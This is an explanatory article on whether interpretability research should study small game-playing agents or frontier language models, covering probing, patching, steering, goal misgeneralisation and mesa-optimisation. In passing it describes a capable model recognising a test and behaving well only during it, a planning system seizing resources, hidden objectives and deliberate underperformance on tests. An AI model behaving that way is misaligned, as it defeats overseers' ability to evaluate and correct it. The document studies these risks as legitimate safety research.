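# Interpreting small game-playing agents or frontier language models: a dispute over research strategy

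## Game-playing agents, language models and the tools for reading them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers choose how to train a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so they can build a working system without knowing how it works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take understanding a network to mean knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. Some researchers mainly want to know whether a network has goals and whether it plans ahead to reach them. They look for answers both in small networks trained to play a single game and in the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT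 and Claude.

### An agent in a maze

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to control a mouse in a grid maze that contains one piece of cheese. The mouse is the agent and the maze is its environment. At each step the agent receives a picture of the maze and takes one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns the only reward, which is 10. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analyzed this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

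Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on such rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory tutorial, defines its aim as maximising the expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. Most training methods discount later rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1, so cheese counts for less the later the agent reaches it.

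An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In the maze, a policy network takes in the picture and outputs five probabilities, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The agent often also has a value function, V(s), which estimates the return to expect from state s under the current policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the mouse stands at a junction where the right path reaches the cheese in 20 steps and the left path in 60. The return from going right is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, and the return from going left is about 5.5. If the policy picks each path half the time, the junction's value is about 6.8. Turning right therefore returns about 1.4 more than expected, so the training algorithm adjusts the network to make that turn more probable.

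During training, the reward makes some actions more likely than others, but no step of the procedure writes a goal into the network. After training, the network runs without a reward, so whatever steers the mouse is inside the network.

### A language model that acts

A language model's first and longest stage of training is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, with no environment to act in. Developers then train it further, now usually with reinforcement learning as well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the resulting agents, which converse with users, inspect and change things through software tools, and receive a success signal only at the end of a long series of steps. In one stage of the training recipe of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model works on terminal, software-engineering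 and search tasks that actually run inside an isolated computer. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, and an attempt may last up to two hours.

Formally, the language model is a policy network, like the maze agent. The state is all the text so far, including whatever the tools returned, the action is the next token, and the model gives a probability for each possible token. But its reward-driven training came after training on a vast store of human writing, so anything goal-like inside it could stem from either. In a maze, anyone can also compute the shortest route to the cheese and compare it with what the network does, while no such calculation exists for "fix this bug" or "advise this customer". There may not even be a value function to examine, that is, a ready-made estimate of how well the attempt is going, because both of these training runs use GRPO, a method that learns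 from groups of attempts and needs no separate value model.

The models also differ in size, which researchers usually measure in parameters, the numbers set during training. The network that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* has about 1.3 million (Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets). The maze network has 3.5 million. GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, has 124 million. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare that figure with their Sokoban network's in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* to show how much easier the Sokoban network should be to study. The download page for a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly two million times as many as the Sokoban network has. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large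 models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world.

The raw parameter count overstates the gap a little, because many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on hardware for running such models, reports that the earlier Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The active part is still about 25,000 times the size of the Sokoban network.

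In this dispute, a *small agent* is a network of roughly a million to a hundred million parameters, trained to act in one game or simulated environment. A *frontier language model* is one of the most capable general language models of its time. GPT-2 small is neither, but it is an example of a language model small enough for a researcher to handle.

### Reading and changing activations

For each picture of the maze, the network's layers compute a succession of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the five probabilities. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. In a network that processes images, they are arranged in channels, each a grid of numbers whose positions correspond to places in the picture. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. If one channel were high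 wherever the cheese lay and low elsewhere, a researcher could see by eye that it mapped the cheese. A language model instead has a long list of activations for each token, with no layout that means anything to a human viewer.

A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's activations. For the maze, a researcher runs the network on thousands of mazes, saves the activations, labels each maze with the cheese's position, and trains the probe to predict that label from the activations. If the probe predicts well on mazes that weren't in its training data, the activations contain information about the cheese's position. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats it as a main limitation of the method that this doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The cheese is visible in the input image, so some information about its position could remain in later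 layers without affecting the choice of action.

A good score can also mislead because a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. Belinkov also notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, since it may be stored in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

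*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in a chosen set of activations. For example, two mazes might have identical walls, with the cheese at the top left in the first and at the bottom right in the second. A researcher runs the network on the first maze and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting a chosen group of channels with the saved values. If the mouse now heads for the top left, where there is no cheese, those channels carry the cheese's position in a form that the rest of the network uses.

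Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two versions of the experiment that are easy to confuse. Suppose the behaviour to explain is the walk to the top left. Copying activations from the top-left run into the other run tests whether they are *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activations being replaced are *necessary* for it. The two tests can give different results. If two groups of channels both carry the position of the cheese and either is enough on its own, replacing one group changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither matters. If the network needs both groups together, copying in only one changes nothing, and the first test misses them.

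Patching also traces only the difference between the two inputs. When both mazes have the same walls, the experiment doesn't show how the network handles walls. Its result holds for mazes like those tested, but may not hold for others. The transplanted values may also put the network into an internal state that no real maze would produce, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the main risks. The network's behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

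A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change behaviour without retraining. Mini and colleagues build one from a single maze. They record the activations at one layer with the cheese present and again with it removed, then subtract the second set from the first to get a vector c. On later runs they replace the activations h at that layer with h + αc, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. They hope that setting α to −1 will make the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. The same method works on text, with pairs of contrasting prompts in place of pairs of mazes.

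Successful steering shows that the direction causally affects behaviour, and gives the researcher a way to change that behaviour. It does not show that the network relies on that direction when no one is steering it, or how the network computes the action from it. Steering is also far from certain to succeed in language models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how later work dampened early optimism by showing that steering was not uniformly reliable. A thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), treats the failures as signs that the behaviour does not correspond to one straight direction in the activations.

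The methods work best together. Researchers can use a probe to find where a network may represent a fact, then intervene there to test whether the network uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies probing as mechanistic work only if someone uses the direction the probe found to intervene.

### Goals, search and the limits of watching

If the cheese is near the top-right corner in every training maze, as it was for the network of Langosco and colleagues, a policy of going to the cheese earns the same reward as a policy of going to the corner. If the cheese is then moved and the mouse still goes to the corner without a wrong turn, it shows *goal misgeneralisation*: competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. A mouse that bumps into walls does not show this, because it is not navigating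 competently.

Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second, p_dev(τ), assumes a mixture of rules with no goal behind them. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, extends the definition to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting.

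Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend, worry more about this failure than about incompetence, which causes accidents. An agent with a wrong goal can use all its skill to reach a bad outcome. The usual remedy may even make the problem worse, because improving the model of the environment that an agent plans with can leave it planning more competently towards the wrong goal, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out.

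The second idea behind the search for goals is mesa-optimisation, which concerns a system's internal workings, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns its behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for good parameters. If the trained network also searches in this way, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. A bottle cap keeps water in well without optimising anything, so good results alone do not show that a system is an optimiser.

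A mouse that goes up and right by habit can misgeneralise without any search, so misgeneralisation does not require a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser can also have exactly the objective its makers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a network to have a coherent objective.

A network can also plan to some degree without doing full search. *Look-ahead* means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. *Search* means comparing several possible lines of action and choosing one. A network that represents the next ten squares of its route and acts on them is looking ahead. If it also represents a route through another corridor and picks the better of the two, it is searching.

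Moving the cheese is an easy way to find out whether the mouse is after the cheese or the corner, but it works only because someone already suspects the corner. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A tester who moved the doors but never repainted them would find no fault, and would not learn whether the agent heads for doors or for red things. For a language model that writes software and runs commands on real machines, nobody can list all the rival goals that fit its past behaviour, let alone test for each. Barez and colleagues add that a capable model, unlike the mouse, may recognise a test and behave well during it.

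Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. In *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems in reinforcement learning, Neel Nanda similarly asks whether models learn internal representations of goals, whether they form plans, and whether anyone can identify either. Barez and colleagues caution that whether such understanding leads to safer systems remains largely untested.

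Interpretability researchers disagree about which networks to study. Some would start with small game-playing agents, because the rules of the environment are known exactly and it may be possible to explain the whole network. Others argue that frontier language models pose the risk, and that studying agents that solve mazes and puzzles may teach little about these models.

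## How research moved from game agents to language models, and partly back

### Atari, 2016 to 2019

The first game-playing networks that researchers looked inside were Atari agents. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a network that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image, which did much to popularize deep reinforcement learning. The next year Zahavy and colleagues used the gradients of such a network to find which pixels mattered most to its decisions. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used saliency maps, pictures of what an agent attends to, partly to find out whether agents act for the right reasons.

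In 2018 researchers at Uber, Google Brain and OpenAI released the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents with software for inspecting them. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), they complained that the field chased record scores and put much less work into finding out what the agents had learned. They blamed practical obstacles: training agents took a great deal of computing power, the algorithms came with incompatible software, and people kept rewriting the same analysis tools. The Zoo therefore offered ready-made agents for 55 games from seven training algorithms, many with snapshots from different points in training.

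Most of the Zoo's own analyses compare those algorithms. Such and colleagues looked at the first layer of each network. Agents trained by gradient methods had rough edge detectors there and gave the newest frame of the game more weight than older ones. Agents trained by evolutionary methods, which mutate networks and keep the best, showed neither pattern as clearly. The team also added noise to the screen and measured how fast scores fell. They trained a classifier to identify from a single frame which algorithm was playing, and it did well in all 13 games they tried. In one agent for the submarine game Seaquest, they found a neuron that responded to submarines by watching its activity during play and then collecting the image patches that activated it most.

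None of these analyses tests what an agent is trying to achieve or whether it plans ahead. Such and colleagues mention safety in passing, saying that releasing the models has value if people want to understand them "both to improve them and to use them safely". They wrote for reinforcement-learning researchers, and Uber announced the paper as part of a workshop on that subject at NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference. Such and colleagues also explained that few people shared trained agents because an Atari agent had little obvious use beyond its game, whereas others could build on a trained vision or language model.

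### CoinRun and the turn to language models

Meanwhile, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI were explaining image classifiers in terms of circuits, small groups of connected neurons that compute something recognisable, such as a curve. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues applied this approach to a reinforcement learning agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They edited the agent's weights by hand to blind it to chosen hazards. Joel Lehman, one of the Zoo's makers, reviewed the paper.

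Hilton and colleagues chose to study an agent for two reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to play a part in increasingly influential AI systems, so people would need to scrutinise the models it produced. Agents were also a good testbed for interpretability techniques, because a game like CoinRun lies between what a network can memorise and what it must generalise. But they thought the most capable future systems would probably be large neural networks, and they were most excited by research that might scale to them. Their case for studying a small agent already depended on what researchers could learn from it about much larger models.

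Hilton soon began working on bigger models directly. In January 2022, still at OpenAI, he published *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, which proposed building language models that rarely state falsehoods they could have avoided. WebGPT, a language model that searches the web, was an early attempt at this. Hilton wanted a practical project that resembled aligning AGI, a system with general human-level abilities, in as many ways as possible. He chose language models because they appeared to be the closest existing systems to AGI in the breadth of their abilities and their understanding of the real world. He expected the work to be most useful if transformative AI was around 10 to 40 years away and used methods resembling modern deep learning.

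The post gives these reasons for choosing language models but none for dropping games. Hilton's proposal still involved reinforcement learning, since it relied on learning from human feedback, which was usually done with PPO, the algorithm that had trained the CoinRun agent. He also discussed the worry that research like WebGPT would encourage models to act on the outside world. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, now lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of mechanistic interpretability.

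Olah went to Anthropic, where in 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the circuits approach to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. Elhage and colleagues treated each head as two circuits, one that determines which tokens the head reads from and one that determines how those tokens affect the output. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues cite this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability and observe that most research in the field has since been on language models.

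Jucys and colleagues also describe a practical advantage of text. To study how GPT-2 compares numbers, Hanna and colleagues could prompt it with a sentence about a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", see how it continued, then change the date and run it again. With an agent, a researcher has to recreate the game situation and the actions that led to it, and the agent may still act differently by chance. Running whole episodes takes a lot of computation, and comparing them is complicated.

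Language models were also easier to study with existing tools. Neel Nanda's library TransformerLens, which lets researchers record and edit activations, worked immediately on GPT-style models but took some effort to adapt to other architectures. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models were also the AI systems that most people had encountered. It is reasonable to infer that these factors, along with jobs at companies that build language models, drew researchers away from games, but Hilton's stated reason was how closely the models resembled AGI.

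### Two papers at the start of 2023

Nanda published his list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, around New Year 2023. In it he named only two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer systems trained by reinforcement learning, and wrote, "I just haven't seen that much work on it!" One paper was the CoinRun study. In the other, Tom McGrath and colleagues used probes to find human chess concepts that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had learned without seeing human games.

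Nanda warned that his expertise was in language models, that he had not reviewed the literature thoroughly, and that he knew the researchers who had led both papers. He was also counting only attempts at reverse engineering, a stricter category than the visualisation work of the Atari years. Even so, two papers is very few for the more than two years since the CoinRun study. Nanda advised newcomers that reinforcement learning might be a bad first project because there was less earlier work to build on.

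Some work from this period was not widely seen because it remained in slides and drafts. Lee Sharkey presented one project, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, with Max Chiswick, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco. Koch and Langosco had helped show that a CoinRun agent could learn to run to the end of a level instead of going for the coin. The project's central tool was a second network that simulated the game. *Saliency as causality*, a write-up of the same kind of approach on CoinRun, explains that simulating the environment with a neural network lets a researcher use gradients to trace an action back to its causes. The write-up is still marked as an unfinished draft.

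Others in the alignment community suggested isolating an agent's objective more directly, by retraining one of the agents that ran to the right and finding the circuit responsible. This looked feasible because the agents were much smaller than the language models in which researchers had already found circuits. Nanda put a version of the task on his list, asking whether anyone could use the CoinRun study's methods to predict the misgeneralisation.

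He wanted more work on agents because he thought AGI would probably involve a lot of reinforcement learning, and that training systems to find creative ways of earning reward was particularly likely to produce dangerous behaviour. In the same list, he also proposed looking for long-term planning in language models trained on human feedback, so he did not treat agents and language models as competing subjects.

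### Small agents again

Several of Nanda's suggestions soon became projects. He had proposed applying transformer-circuit methods to a *decision transformer*, a transformer trained on recordings of play. It uses the current situation and a target for the reward still to be earned to predict an action that fits the target. It plays well when the target is high and should play badly when the target is −1. Much of the software used on language models also works on it because the basic architecture is the same.

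In early 2023, at Paul Colognese's suggestion, Joseph Bloom trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to cross a small grid with moving obstacles. The reward was up to 1 for reaching the goal square and −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle. Bloom removed some standard components from the network so that the contributions to each decision could be added up.

Part of the decision depended on two weights. The grid software describes every square by an object number and a colour number. For the square straight ahead, the network multiplied the first by 0.27 and the second by −0.742, and a higher sum favoured moving forward over turning right. A wall, with object number 2 and colour number 5, gave −3.17. The goal gave 1.42. An obstacle gave 0.14, which slightly favoured walking into it, but Bloom found that one of the attention heads did much to keep the agent away from obstacles.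 When he replaced the head's output with its average value and set the target to 0.9, the agent walked into obstacles.

The numbering also explained why, in earlier versions, agents that had learned to avoid obstacles avoided the goal as well. The goal was object 8 and an obstacle was object 6, so the network received an obstacle as three-quarters of a goal. Bloom regarded the work as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and had picked training settings that favoured an interpretable network. He planned to move on to harder games, eventually Atari and beyond.

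The maze project began at about the same time. Alex Turner supervised it as part of MATS. The team wanted to understand and control how Langosco and colleagues' network chose between the cheese and the corner. Two other projects looked for planning. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the chess network Leela represents future moves. That July, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI announced their work on Sokoban and linked to Nanda's list. Nanda had suggested studying a small version of the agents built by Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, who had found signs that networks learned to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Thomas Bush and colleagues published a separate Sokoban study in 2025.

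### Minecraft and ForageWorld

Other researchers studied agents in richer game worlds. Jucys and colleagues studied VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image with a simulated keyboard and mouse. It has 250 million parameters, too many to count as a small agent in this dispute. Like a modern language model, it first learned to imitate people, from 70,000 hours of video of human play, and then had reinforcement learning, for more than 230,000 hours of game time. Jucys and colleagues chose it because it was among the largest and most capable agents of its kind that outsiders could study, and because they wanted to see whether methods designed for language would work elsewhere.

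Jucys and colleagues first asked how VPT stays on task. It makes a diamond pickaxe in only about 2% of episodes, and doing so takes 3 to 10 minutes, yet the network can look back over only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. By plotting the attention weights, they found that it always attends to the last few frames and to certain earlier ones, such as those where a block breaks or a message about a new tool appears. They suggest that the agent uses the earlier frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached, but call this speculative. Disabling a single attention head changed what the agent did only when it was already undecided.

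For their most striking result, the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves in the game, knowing that vision models often recognise objects by misleading features. VPT attacked the villager as if it were a tree trunk, but the villager usually ran off and VPT stopped attacking. When invisible barriers held the villager still, VPT punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

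Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The label is doubtful because, by their own account, VPT mistakes the villager for a tree, so it may still be pursuing wood as intended. The discovery also came more from knowing how vision models fail than from reading VPT's activations. Another of their experiments shows how slow such work can be. On the first try, an agent that had been given logs picked them up, dropped them and went looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this happen again.

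Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, came to agents from neuroscience. The group, most of them at Harvard, built ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which an agent sees only its surroundings and has to find food and water, sleep, and escape predators. Food grows back slowly, so the agent does best if it remembers several places to eat. Each life takes place on a new map. At every step the reward is

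0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

which comes to 0.5 when all four levels are above 5 and falls by 0.2 for each one that drops below it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed the agent as they would an animal. They divided its path into stretches and found that on a new map it explores in widening loops from its starting point, much as some insects do, and later travels more directly between places where it has found food. The agent was not rewarded for exploration itself. They then trained probes to predict the agent's past and future positions from the network's 512 internal memory values. The predictions stayed accurate at least 50 to 100 steps into the future, which the team took as a sign of planning, although the network had no built-in model of its world.

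That evidence is weaker than it sounds. In some of the experiments, training also rewarded the network for reporting its own position, so its memory holds good spatial information partly because it was trained to. If an agent moves along regular routes, a probe might predict its future position from its present location and heading, even if the network never represents the future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a forecast based on average movement as their comparison, which does not rule this out.

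The 2025 paper mentions alignment as one motive alongside goals in neuroscience and reinforcement learning. In an April 2026 article on the same work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan open with the needs of AI safety, then suggest experiments on insects, environments with several agents, and uses in robots and drones. They also hope that others will apply the same kind of behavioural analysis to transformers.

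### Where the people were by the end of 2025

The revival was small compared with the growth of language-model research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse engineering networks. Another 50 to 100 worked on sparse coding, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features. According to the review, "everyone, roughly" was funding this work. Between 30 and 60 worked on pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems instead of trying to explain a whole network. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned to this approach.

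The review has no category for interpreting game-playing agents. Of the 33 works it lists under reverse engineering, three are about such agents, two on Sokoban and one on AlphaZero. If staff were divided in the same proportion, between 9 and 18 people would work on them. This estimate is very crude because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and the categories overlap. Bush's Sokoban paper also appears under reinforcement-learning safety, which had an estimated 20 to 70 researchers, but most of the work listed there concerns rewards and training rather than how agents work internally.

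Many of the people behind the agent projects had moved as well. Bloom was at the British government's AI Security Institute, looking inside language models for signs that they were deliberately underperforming on tests. Jenner was at Google DeepMind, working on ways to monitor language models' written reasoning. Turner was there too and had tried steering Gemini, the company's language model. McGrath was studying how further training can give models rare, unwanted behaviours. Sharkey and Braun had turned to a general method for splitting a network's parameters into understandable parts.

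These moves are easier to document than the reasons for them. In 2023, Bloom planned to continue with harder games, so he changed course at some point. Turner and Jenner had joined a company that builds frontier models, which may have influenced what they studied, but that is an inference.

Researchers sometimes asked the same question about a different network. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes a 2025 paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives. The authors it lists for the paper include Olah and Shan Carter, who had both worked on the CoinRun study, and Monte MacDiarmid and Austin Meek, who had worked on the maze.

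## The case for studying small agents

Researchers who stayed with small agents, or returned to them after 2023, have given five main reasons. They can check an interpretation against known answers. The networks are small enough to analyse thoroughly with few resources. The agents are shaped by reward alone, like those in the original worry about learned goals. People who build goal detectors need somewhere to test them. Finally, advanced AI seemed likely to involve much reinforcement learning. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so one can fail without the others failing.

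### Known answers

A researcher studying a Sokoban agent knows the exact rules and what training rewarded, and can often compute the best solution with an ordinary search program. This makes it possible to disprove a claim about the inside of the network.

An agent is playing a puzzle with one box and a target two squares below it and two to the right. Someone reads the network's activations before the first move and says that the agent plans to push the box down twice, then right twice. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of claim into a label for each square. The label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never" if no box will leave it again. On their 8-by-8 board, the claim labels two squares "down", two "right" and the other 60 "never". If the agent then pushes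 the box down twice and right twice, all 64 labels are correct. If it instead pushes the box right twice, then down twice, seven are wrong.

Even the wrong claim matches 57 of the 64 labels (89%), because most squares never have a box on them. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each type of label and averaged the scores, so that a probe couldn't do well by answering "never" everywhere. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained probes that saw only the board and not the agent's activations. If those had done equally well, the forecasts would not have been evidence of what the network represents.

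An accurate forecast still doesn't prove that the agent is following a plan. The 2024 Sokoban paper by Taufeeque and colleagues sets two conditions for calling something a plan. A simple model m, such as a probe, takes the activations z_t at step t and a position s_k that might arise at a later step k, and predicts the action a_k. The first condition is that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) holds accurately enough, on average, for the steps after t. The second is that it still holds when a researcher changes z_t. The plan that m reads out must change, and the agent's moves must change with it.

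Bush and colleagues tested the second condition on two sets of 200 levels, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-built levels. In one set, the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it usually did.

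When researchers know an agent's reward, they can also check what the network has learned against it. The Sokoban agent in the FAR AI studies earns 1 for each of four boxes placed on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. A solution in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, and one in 50 steps earns 9. A network that had learned exactly this objective would value the shorter solution 2 points higher. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare the values they found inside the network with the rewards used in training.

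Mini and colleagues did something similar with the maze agent's behaviour. Discounted reward depends on how many steps away the cheese is, so a mouse that only maximised this reward would ignore the straight-line distance. Before the project began, Alex Turner proposed testing whether the trained mouse ignored it. The team fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 more. For two routes of the same length, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line. Turner had expected this from shard theory, his view that training builds several motives which different situations activate. The same analysis also found that mice farther from the top-right corner at the decision point were more likely to choose the cheese. The researchers had expected the opposite and could not fully explain the result. They had each recorded predictions in advance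 to guard against hindsight bias, as Turner (writing as TurnTrout) explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

None of these checks shows which goal the network actually learned. Researchers have the rules, the reward and the agent's moves, but the reward only shows which goal the network was supposed to learn. The argument from known answers is therefore strong for claims about plans and weaker for claims about goals, unless someone can build a network whose goal they know.

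### Size and cost

The Sokoban network has three layers of 32 channels each, few enough for Taufeeque and colleagues to inspect all 96 by hand. They could also read parts of the planning procedure directly from the network's weights, and an explanation drawn from the weights applies to every input. They contrast this with research on language models, including a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which each explanation comes from experiments with a particular prompt and is valid only for that prompt.

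Small networks also take little compute to train, so a researcher can train several and check whether a result was a fluke. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks, each trained from a different random start. No university could train a frontier language model five times to check a finding. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million moves, using a Cambridge University computing cluster. They saved a copy after every million moves for the first 50 million, so they could watch the plans appear. Mini and colleagues used a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had already published, so they did not have to train anything.

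In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner estimates that his work on the chess network Leela took three to four months of full-time labour, with no earlier experience of interpretability. That is a short time for a published result, but he spent some of it building tools that language-model researchers already had, and he never had time to follow up many of his observations.

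The argument assumes that a network can be small enough to understand and still contain something worth understanding. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda advises beginners to train the smallest network that works, but warns that some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, are too simple to be interesting. A network that has memorised a fixed series of steps contains no planning to study. Nanda also isn't sure that smaller networks are easier to interpret. In his experience, small language models were easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models were harder.

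The choice of task matters as well. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained one small transformer to solve mazes and another to follow paths without forks. They could reconstruct the whole maze from the first model's activations at a single token, but the second model had formed no such map. Following a path without forks doesn't require a map, since there are no routes to choose between. However, the second model was also much smaller, with 1.2 million parameters against 9.6 million, so the task may not be the only cause.

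Nobody has yet explained a planning agent completely. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. Their study and Jenner's are the best tests of how completely researchers can analyse a small agent.

### Goals that come from reward

A Sokoban agent closely fits the original worry about mesa-optimisers, that a network selected for reward may end up with an objective of its own. The agent was not trained on text or human play, so any goal it has came from the reward, the levels and the design of the network. Researchers cannot be sure of this with a language model, because it first learned from human writing.

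Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then a researcher at FAR AI, explained his choice in a December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*. He thought that AI systems planning for long-term goals were the most likely source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) that could arise without human intervention, though he did not think they made up most existential risk. Seizing resources is a useful step towards many different goals, so a planning system might do it whatever it ultimately wanted. People had long discussed this but had done very little experimental work on it. He wanted to find out whether networks acquire long-term goals in practice, and ideally to be able to tell whether any particular model is goal-directed. He had left language models aside because "it seems hard to probe for their goals ... whatever they are".

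Researchers also need labels to train a probe. In Sokoban, the obvious candidates are the positions of the targets, or how well a plan gets boxes onto them. For a language model that drafts letters, fixes software and plays characters on request, it isn't clear what the label should be, so better tools alone would not solve this problem.

The argument fails if small agents lack the kind of goals that people fear, a doubt Jenner raised about his own project. The definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an explicit representation of the objective, and the usual safety concerns apply to a general search procedure that could be pointed at a different goal. Jenner did not expect to find either in Leela. A chess network might compare lines of play using many chess-specific rules of thumb without representing "win the game" anywhere. He attributed only about 10% of his motivation to getting a simple,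 real example of learned search, and another 10% to finding out whether search arises naturally. Looking back, he thought the results were scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

Taufeeque and colleagues take the opposite view of their Sokoban network, presenting it as proof that there are mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. They say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, optimise a goal internally. Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser depends on how much of its planning amounts to search, and on whether what it uses to choose between plans counts as an objective.

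The other half of the argument is that a language model's goals are too hard to study. This claim has become easier to test since Garriga-Alonso spoke. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies this question in language models, which he avoided. If researchers can reliably identify goals in these models, small agents lose one of their main advantages.

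### Testing the detectors

Suppose that a company announces a tool that reads the goals of its language model. Before trusting it, one would want to see it work on a network whose goal and planning were already understood. If the tool reported that a known planner did not plan, its verdict on a much larger network would carry little weight. FAR AI built a research programme around this idea. Garriga-Alonso described the early steps in his talk, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, stated the later ones:

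1. Build toy networks that contain a known representation of reward, and test whether probes can recover it.
2. Try the same probes on more realistic agents, which have learned whatever they contain through training.
3. Use what those agents reveal to build better toy networks, and repeat.
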